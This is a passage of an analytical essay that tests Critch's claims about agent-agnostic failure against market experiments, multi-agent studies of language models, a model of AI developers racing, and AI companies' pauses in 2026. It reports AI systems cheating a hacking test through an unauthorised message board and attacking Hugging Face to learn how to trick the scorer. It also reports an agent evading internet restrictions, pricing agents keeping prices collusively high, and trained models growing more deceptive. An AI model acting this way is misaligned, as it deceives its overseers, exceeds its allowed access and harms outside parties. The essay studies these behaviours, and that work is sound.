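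The critic nevertheless described a version in which developers know how to make AI truthful but choose not to. In it, about 20 companies develop the most advanced systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. People prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Truthful systems make their developers look bad, so the developers stop selling them, and eventually even their own staff have no truthful AI to consult. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still not a large threat, because systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check, that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and employees have strong reasons to want the truth.

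In this version, making the AI systems truthful would prevent the disaster only if people kept using them, and customers who prefer flattery would soon switch back to systems that provide it. Changing what customers want would therefore prevent the disaster, while changing only the AI systems would not.

### Critch's later view

Critch had also come to emphasise what people want. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. Of this, 35% came from losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expected by the end of 2029 with 80% confidence, and another 50% from people gradually ceding control to AI after that. He stressed that the two figures do not overlap, so on his estimates humanity has about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out from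 the second danger if it survives the first.

In 2021 he had put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more this century. The two estimates cover somewhat different events, but he had clearly become much more pessimistic. He based his forecast of when AGI would arrive on years of study and private forecasting, but gave no calculation for the risks of extinction.

He calls the second danger "industrial dehumanization". It follows much the same course as the Production Web, but he now gives a different reason for expecting people to die out. He thinks between 1% and 10% of people will accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls successionism. He expects the process to make these people more powerful until they die too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he believes more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already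 feel this way.

Better single-agent alignment would not prevent this, because the machines could be obeying successionist owners, much as the technology in his earlier story does what the members of a subculture want. The owners' role makes his explanation partly agent-centred, since the process depends on people with unusual goals, while competition explains how they gain power.

That power could take some time to grow. If successionists owned 1% of the world's wealth and increased it by 20% a year, while everyone else's grew by 5%, they would need about 34 years to own half of the total. Starting with 10%, they would need 16 to 17 years. Critch places most of this danger between 2030 and 2040, so the successionists' wealth would have to grow much faster than that, or they would have to do fatal damage with far less than half of the total. A commenter argued that most economic and political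 power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the difficulty would be convincing them it was coming. If the process took years, AI could help convince them.

Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. His company uses AI to gather patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for doctors' appointments. He wants these industries to lobby for people the way other industries lobby for themselves. This would rebuild some of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove, because a healthcare company needs living patients.

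The healthcare industry also needs patients who can pay. A commenter asked how people could keep their influence if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that people would have to keep some power over machines to survive, which he thought they had about a 15% chance of doing. In the example of the automated country, the workers pay their doctors mostly out of the €45 billion from the government. If the government stops paying, the healthcare companies lose most of those customers and much of their reason to lobby for keeping people alive.

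## Experiments that change the agents and keep the structure

Most of the evidence so far about what other agents would do in the same roles consists of stories and arguments. In a small market, researchers can run the replacement test directly by changing the traders and comparing the results. The economists Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named random prices and had no goals.

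### Traders who bid at random

The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and a trade occurs when a buyer's bid reaches a seller's asking price. Gode and Sunder's only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the goods were worth to her and no seller could accept less than his costs. This was enough to raise the market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain, close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

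An example shows how random bids can have such an orderly result. Suppose a seller's costs are €30, and two buyers value the goods at €100 and €50. Each buyer bids at random between zero and her own value, and the seller asks for a random price between €30 and €100. The first buyer's bid reaches the asking price 35% of the time, and the second buyer's only 6%. The buyer who would gain more is about six times as likely to get the goods on any one attempt, although neither buyer is trying to gain anything.

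The market passes the replacement test more convincingly than anything in Critch's stories, but how far the result extends depends on what prevents traders from trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder treat this restriction as part of the market. In many real markets nothing blocks such trades, and people avoid them because they want to keep their money. The restriction is then a trait of the traders, and the result covers only traders who have it. The result also covers only traders who keep naming prices, because nobody would trade if they all waited for somebody else to start.

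The answer also depends on which outcome one measures. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average prices can be far from the level economic theory predicts. Suppose 20 sellers each have one item that costs them €50, and ten buyers each value an item at €100. Theory predicts a price near €50, because sellers without a customer would undercut the others. Random traders would agree on prices anywhere between €50 and €100. Given enough time, every buyer would still get an item, so the market would be fully efficient even though prices would be above the predicted level. Cliff and Bruten also designed a slightly more capable program that adjusts its prices as it trades, and it performed better than the random traders.

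### Changing both the model and the rules

In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four language models trade in the same small market under five sets of rules. Four buyers value the goods at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. At best, three trades produce a total gain of 120. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Sellers post prices in a posted-offer market and buyers post them in a posted-bid market, and the other side accepts or passes. In bilateral bargaining, buyers and sellers meet in random pairs and each names one price. Chupilkin ran ten markets of five rounds for each combination of model and rules. The table gives the efficiency of each combination as a percentage.

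| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Call market** | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| **Double auction** | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| **Posted offers** | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| **Posted bids** | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| **Bilateral bargaining** | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| **Average** | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

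The averages differ by 32 points between the best and worst rules, and by 24 points between the best and worst models. But much depends on the combination of rules and model. Gemini obtained all the possible gains in the call market but only about a third in the double auction, where the other three models obtained at least 80%. The rules account for about 32% of the variation among the 20 results, and the models for 22%. The remaining 46% comes from particular combinations, and partly from chance.

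Gemini did much worse than random bidding in the double auction, which seems to contradict Gode and Sunder, but the two auctions differ. Chupilkin's traders act only once in each round, so a trader who names a poor price cannot try again. The ban on trading at a loss is also only an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. Chupilkin warns against treating the figures as stable facts about language models, because the experiment used one set of values and costs, short prompts and only five rounds.

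*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with seven models, five rules and 33,924 games. Three players, all running on the same model, hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute a required amount to a common fund. If the fund is still short at the end, all surviving players die. Under one rule, nobody dies before then. Under the other four, one player dies after each earlier round in which the fund is short. Depending on the rule, this is a random player, the loser of a vote, the poorest player or the richest.

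The rule matters, for example, when the players hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. If the poorest player dies, the other two can pay nothing in the first round, let that player die, and then reach the target with their 11 units. They could have reached it without the death, but each would rather keep its resources for a while.

Changing the rule moved the average share of players who died by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model, and changing the model moved it by 31 to 68 points, depending on the rule. When we divide the variation as before, the models account for about 38%, the rules for 27%, and combinations of the two for the rest. This seems to reverse Chupilkin's result, mostly because of GPT-5.1, whose players died most often. Without that model, the rules account for 34% and the models for 23%, much as in Chupilkin's markets. A general claim that structure matters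 more or less than agents is therefore hard to defend on this evidence, because adding or removing one model can change the answer.

Some of Chen's results held for every model. Killing the poorest player was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 set-ups, and the poorest died in 30% to 87% of the games under that rule. A designer could reject the rule without knowing which model would play. But she would need to know the model to choose the best rule, because killing the richest was safest for Gemini 3 Pro and most dangerous for four other models.

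Chen also changed the goal in the prompt, which comes closer to Critch's question about alignment. Under the original prompt, GPT-5.1's players were to survive and become the richest, and the poorest died in 87% of games under the rule that targeted them. A cooperative goal reduced the figure only to 68%. Changing the description of the rule had a greater effect, at least in one-round games, where deleting the sentence that named the poorest as the victim reduced such deaths from 81% to 22%, although the payoffs stayed the same. In three-round games the figure was 65%, because players could work out the rule from who had died.

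These tests involved one model and 17 set-ups, and a new line in a prompt may change a model's goals much less than training would. Still, they are evidence against defining a structure only by its payoffs, because an incentive affected these players only once they knew about it. How quickly they found out depended on the wording and on how well they could reason.

Results from other 2026 experiments are also mixed. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) compares forms of organisation modelled on historical institutions, using three language models and two sets of tasks. The best and worst organisations differed by more than 57 points on a single model, but the ranking changed with the model and the task. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) places models in positions of authority to see whether they break the rules, and finds that the structure of government usually matters more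 than the choice of model. However, sufficiently capable models can overwhelm this effect when constraints are weak. This exception matters for predictions about AI because the most capable models are the ones likely to receive authority.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the agents affected cooperation more than the structure did. Two different contact networks led to similar levels of cooperation, as they had in an experiment with people. Switching to another model changed how cooperation developed over time, and so did modifying a model while keeping the same base version. This result also depends on the range of structures tested, since the two networks may have been too alike to make a difference.

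### Rules in place of ability

In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) varied both a group's rules and its members' capability, and found that which of the two needs improving depends on why the group is failing. One task has 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each with a clue to the right answer. Four workers running on a small model (8 billion parameters) each see four cards. A program checks their reports against the cards and combines the clues in one table, and the small model works out the answer from that table. This arrangement beat a 70-billion-parameter model using the same number of calls by 58 percentage points.

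The result depends on the workers seeing all the clues. When only three workers saw two cards each, accuracy fell from 100% to 26%. A more capable model can reason better about the clues it has, but it cannot use clues it never receives. In another task, several reports repeated the same mistake. The small model did 68 points better than the large one when the rules required checking each report against the original record. Voting did not solve this problem, because the repeated mistake won the vote.

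Better rules helped less when the workers had to keep track of changing facts. The benefit was 15 points for two models and 30 for a third, and only the 30-point benefit was clearly different from zero. Han also expects rules to lose their advantage if nobody can check the reports, or if a stronger model can do the same work directly. He built each task around a particular obstacle, so the results show when rules can replace ability but not how often real organisations face those obstacles. The results also concern abilities much more than goals, and a company whose software had the wrong goal could still use up the drinking water even with complete information.

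### Prices that stay high without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies a close counterpart of the price war between two petrol stations. Two language models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They are told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should collude. Each can see the other's past prices, but they have no other way to communicate. The goods cost 1 to make. Under the demand formula, the price would be about 1.47 if each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, and about 1.92 if a monopolist owned both firms.

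Two agents running on GPT-4, with instructions that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a rival, charged an average of 1.69 in the last 50 rounds, about halfway between these levels. They charged more when the instructions instead repeated the importance of profit. When Fish and colleagues tried the profit instructions on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79. Prices therefore stayed high with a much more capable model.

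The agents' reasoning helped keep prices up. Each agent wrote plans for the next round, and many of the plans warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings mattered, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it did without the change. But telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which in theory should weaken the fear of retaliation, barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 instead of 1.689.

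The incentives also differ from those at the petrol stations. The two firms sell slightly different products, so a small price cut does not win all of a rival's customers. This explains why even the competitive price is well above cost. To explain why the agents charge more than that, one has to look at how they expect a rival to respond, as with petrol station owners who think ahead.

Fish and colleagues also paired two agents with different instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. It also led the rival to charge less than when both agents had the rival's instructions. All the agents in these experiments were supposed to pursue their firm's profit, so the experiments test changes to abilities and wording rather than to basic goals. An agent that also cared about customers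 might have cut its price and accepted the lower profit.

### Training on what wins

Competition can also change the agents. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on audience reactions. Each model wrote alternative sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The model then trained on the winning messages, and in one version it also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked samples from before and after training for false claims and other harmful content.

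Training generally made the models more popular, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm it also made harmful messages more common. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while the posts became more popular. The same competitive pressure therefore usually increased harmful messages in both models, but by widely varying amounts.

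The connection between winning and deceiving is weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but their detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. With the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, winning 50.1% of comparisons, yet the share with false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. It is hard to describe that rise as a trade-off for better sales. Training on messages chosen at random would help separate the effect of competition from the effect of further training of any kind.

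The gains in popularity also extended from simulated readers to human ones, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment also roughly measures one effect in the earlier toy model of competition and alignment, that of competition on the agents. But it compares models trained on an audience with models that were not, always with two competing messages, so it doesn't show whether fiercer competition would make the models less honest.

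### Five copies of one fisherman

Many experiments with language models use the same model in every role. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a renewable resource. In one version, they are fishermen who decide each month how many tons to take from a lake. If they take too much, the fish die out and everyone's income ends, so even a selfish fisherman who thought ahead would hold back to some extent. Whether the fish survived depended on which model played the fishermen, though the models from 2024 are now several generations old.

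GovSim's five agents each run on a separate copy of the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Later researchers have often kept this arrangement deliberately. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every fisherman in a team the same model so that differences in ability don't create leaders or let some agents exploit others. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), which studies how agents delegate tasks, uses the same family of models for all three roles in its main experiments.

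Using identical agents is sensible if the aim is to study relationships or rules, but it makes the role-swap test impossible to fail. If two fishermen are identical, swapping them leaves the same kind of agent in each position, so the results can differ only by chance. The process would look agent-agnostic even if a different kind of fisherman would have emptied the lake.

Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Cautious fishermen always take 10 tons each a month, and greedy ones take 20. Five cautious fishermen can take 50 tons a month forever, while five greedy ones empty the lake in the first month. Testing only these two teams would correctly suggest that the outcome depends on the agents, but it would miss something important about the structure that shows up in mixed teams. Replacing one of the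 five cautious fishermen with a greedy one is enough to empty the lake in the third month, whereas replacing one of the five greedy fishermen with a cautious one delays the end by only a month.

In this lake, making one agent less greedy would barely help, but making all of them less greedy would save the fish. That is compatible with both Critch's conjecture that aligning one AI system or company might not prevent a catastrophe and the view that aligning all of them would. Researchers would need to test mixed teams to find out how many agents have to change. Chupilkin's markets and Chen's games each use one model at a time, so changing the model changes every agent. The pair of pricing agents with different instructions is a small exception. The lake example also leaves out how real fishermen might respond to a greedy neighbour, such as by complaining or by taking more themselves.

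Copies can also develop a shared tendency that none of them shows alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues studied groups of agents that met repeatedly, remembered earlier encounters and settled on shared conventions. The agents could appear unbiased in their first choice but still come to favour a particular convention as a group. The bias appeared once their conversations had given them different memories.

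For example, suppose every agent starts by choosing label A or B with equal probability. After a failed attempt to match, an agent that said B switches 60% of the time, and one that said A switches 50% of the time. Asking each agent for a first choice would not reveal this difference, but over many meetings the group would drift towards A. The drift requires interactions, so a structural account can explain part of it, but the difference in switching rates is a property of the model. If agents switched equally often from either label, the group would be no more likely to settle on A than on B.

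### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. The test was not designed to study cooperation, but about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described their behaviour the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it worked on with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

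Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, describes how the agents divided the work among themselves, though nobody had assigned them roles. One agent started the message board, another with a larger budget organised much of the work, and some ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

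A structural explanation would stress the test, the scoring and the messages that let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others within hours. An agent-centred explanation would stress the model behind most of the attack, an internal OpenAI system that the investigators call "highly persistent". Most of the agents shared this model, so differences in tasks, budgets and information probably explain how they divided the work, and why about 500 agents did not join the attack, better than differences in goals do.

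The obvious replacement experiment would run a different model through the same test with the same means of communication. There is only a hint of the result in the incident. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the agents ran on it. If 5% of them did, they were as active as the others, but if half did, they were far less active and the choice of model mattered a great deal.

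There is better evidence that the agent who started the message board was replaceable. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, though the investigators did not examine that period. If so, removing the founder of the July board would probably not have stopped communication between the agents for long, since other copies had already found ways to communicate.

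## The race among AI developers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's first example of similar earlier thinking is the idea that competing AI companies race to the bottom on safety. He counts this race as a robust agent-agnostic process because any company that tries to keep its safety standards falls behind. But he notes that some industries have raced to the top or to the middle, and that competition will probably work differently across industries.

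### Why teams cut safety

Critch cites a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

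Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 2, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, a gain of 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, an average loss of 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

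With five teams, the same cut still gains 0.005, but each team would have won anyway only a fifth of the time, so the cost is just 0.002. All five therefore reduce their safety. As they do, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. Further cuts stop paying once safety has fallen to 0.4, where the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, *n* teams settle at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

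or at total safety if this is more than 1.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks. If two teams each know only their own capability, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one with the maximum capability of 2 takes every precaution. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The table gives the risk of disaster for *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

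| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the five-team risks to 20%, 44% and 45%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and that mergers would reduce the number of competitors. But adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one will win.

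Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so swapping the teams' attitudes would change nothing, as with GovSim's five identical fishermen. The replacement test becomes possible if enmity can differ between teams. Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader, 0.3 ahead, doesn't mind losing. It still chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the second team would win with a more dangerous AI. If the second team's enmity were halved to 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. In this version, replacing the leader with a better-intentioned team achieves nothing, but reducing its closest rival's enmity helps a great deal.

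The result depends on the leader having no other way to influence its rival. The model also has a single finish line, and a disaster ends the race. Real companies release one AI system after another, can learn from their failures, and can try to persuade one another to slow down.

### A pledge that depends on the lead

Anthropic is a good test of Critch's claim. Its founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot but held it back for more safety tests and because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid triggering a race. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and a race began anyway. Holding Claude back may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but it delayed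 the race by a few months at most.

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. It hoped competitors would do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Anthropic then loosened its own. The 2023 version promised to define its fourth safety level before the company reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had set thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

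In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition resembles the racing model with public capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Later that year, Amodei made the related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

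The change is good evidence for Critch's view, because even a company founded for the sake of safety made its caution depend on its rivals. Competition did not drive Anthropic out of business, so the change looks like a response to incentives rather than elimination. But a written policy is only part of a company's conduct, and Anthropic also held back Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public, from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the company, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

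The Mythos delay is compatible with either account. Any company with a lead of several months can wait without falling behind, and another company might have used the same lead to win customers. *El dilema de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a much shorter delay in February 2025, when rivals were also hurrying to release models. Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, so Amodei ordered more tests, which took almost a week and found the model less capable than staff had feared. These two cases don't show whether Anthropic waited longer in 2026 because it had a bigger lead or because Mythos was more dangerous.

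### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

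OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributed the decision to an agent that had evaded restrictions during a training run. OpenAI later said the pause had "a real competitive cost", according to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal).

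These pauses contradict the simplest version of a race to the bottom, in which no company can afford to stop. But they are little evidence about whether it matters who is in charge, because almost any company would have reasons to stop if its software had just attacked another business. It might face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. Incidents like these may work as a control loop that restores some caution whenever a company cuts safety too far. The racing model leaves this loop out because the only failure it includes is a final disaster. The loop works only if a company notices small failures before it has a catastrophic one.

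Staff at AI companies had called for a slower pace in a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase in September. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment.

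The step Anthropic chose to take alone was letting evaluators in, which a company can do without losing much of its lead. Limiting its own progress would let rivals catch up. Altman's quick response shows that one company's example can change another's plans, at least when the change requires little sacrifice. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, fewer releases would protect people from misuse while the companies continued to race internally.

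Altman went further in a longer statement that month, covered in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. In Critch's example of boards that stop checking their AI systems, antitrust law helps prevent an agreement to slow down. Altman thought companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption, but he wanted governments to help with international coordination.

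Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies can delay models for safety on their own, the pressure to cut safety is weaker than Critch suggests. But one delay is weak evidence of what Meta would do if caution meant falling behind competitors.

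Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump had rejected the proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might find that a company had broken its promises, but the accord gives rivals no guarantee that the company would then stop.

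### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence that its own priorities matter. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

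He considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. According to UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the time, so the real loss is probably smaller.

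Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already told prospective investors on 26 October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, partly to protect the model from theft. Since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But the company also had business reasons to protect its model, and it announced the delay as a safety measure just 11 days after its shares began trading.

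Anthropic also kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November. The Tribune article *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. These releases do not break Amodei's promise, since he had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but allowing so much activity also makes the promise hard to test.

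The clearest sign of competitive pressure is the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require. Amodei fears that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors until people can no longer control the process. Anthropic therefore now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended that the law require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He called the shorter wait an experiment and said it might get longer, so rivalry may not explain the whole difference. But rivals are only a few months behind, and a company that waited 90 days alone after each new model could soon lose its lead.

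On the same day, OpenAI published an essay calling for shared standards so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether others follow similar standards. It also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it regards as its closest approximation of a model's intelligence. In the racing model, publishing this could make matters worse, since rivals that know exactly how close they are have more reason to take risks. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could have the same effect. The racing model doesn't include the benefit of verifying that a rival is keeping its promises. Embedded evaluators could provide some of this benefit without adding to the danger if they published what companies do about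 safety but not how fast they are progressing.

### Whether caution costs a company its lead

Critch's claim depends on cautious companies falling behind, but Amodei thinks they can instead start a race to the top. He says that many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after several candidates do so. This mechanism is structural because it works through competition for staff, but someone has to start it. Amodei thinks it works best when the leading company starts it, though others can too.

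Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for its delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. However, index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major index, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, because it encourages other developers to copy its safety practices but its rapid progress also pushes them to build more powerful systems sooner. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. He also suspects that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turn down about how much it matters to recruits.

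Google released new models without waiting for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's proposal, counts four new Google frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had probably been preparing them for months, so their release doesn't show how it responded to Anthropic's delay. What Google trains in early 2027 will show more about its response.

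### Comparing one leader with another

To test whether the leading developer's identity matters, researchers would need to compare different leaders in similar positions. For each new frontier model, they could record how long the company held it back, how far the company was ahead of its nearest rival, what the model's safety tests found, and whether the company had recently had an incident. Suppose two companies take turns in the lead. If both hold models back for four weeks when they are three months ahead and for one week when they are three weeks ahead, the size of the lead explains the delay. If one waits ten weeks and the other two weeks with the same lead and similar test results, and the difference persists each time they change places, the leader's identity matters.

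It would take years to collect enough cases. If chance alone decided which company waited longer in each matched pair of releases, the same company would wait longer in all four of four pairs with a probability of 1 in 8, and in all eight of eight pairs with a probability of 1 in 128. The pairs would also not be independent, because an event such as the attack on Hugging Face can make every company more careful at once. Researchers would also need better records. METR's evaluators spent more than two months inside Anthropic in 2026, but the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

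Anthropic's delay could soon provide one useful case. Amodei has said that the company will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. If Anthropic extended the delay even after a rival overtook it, without a new incident or a legal requirement, the decision would be hard to explain by incentives common to all leading developers. If Anthropic began training as soon as a rival drew level, it would seem to matter much less which company was making the decision.

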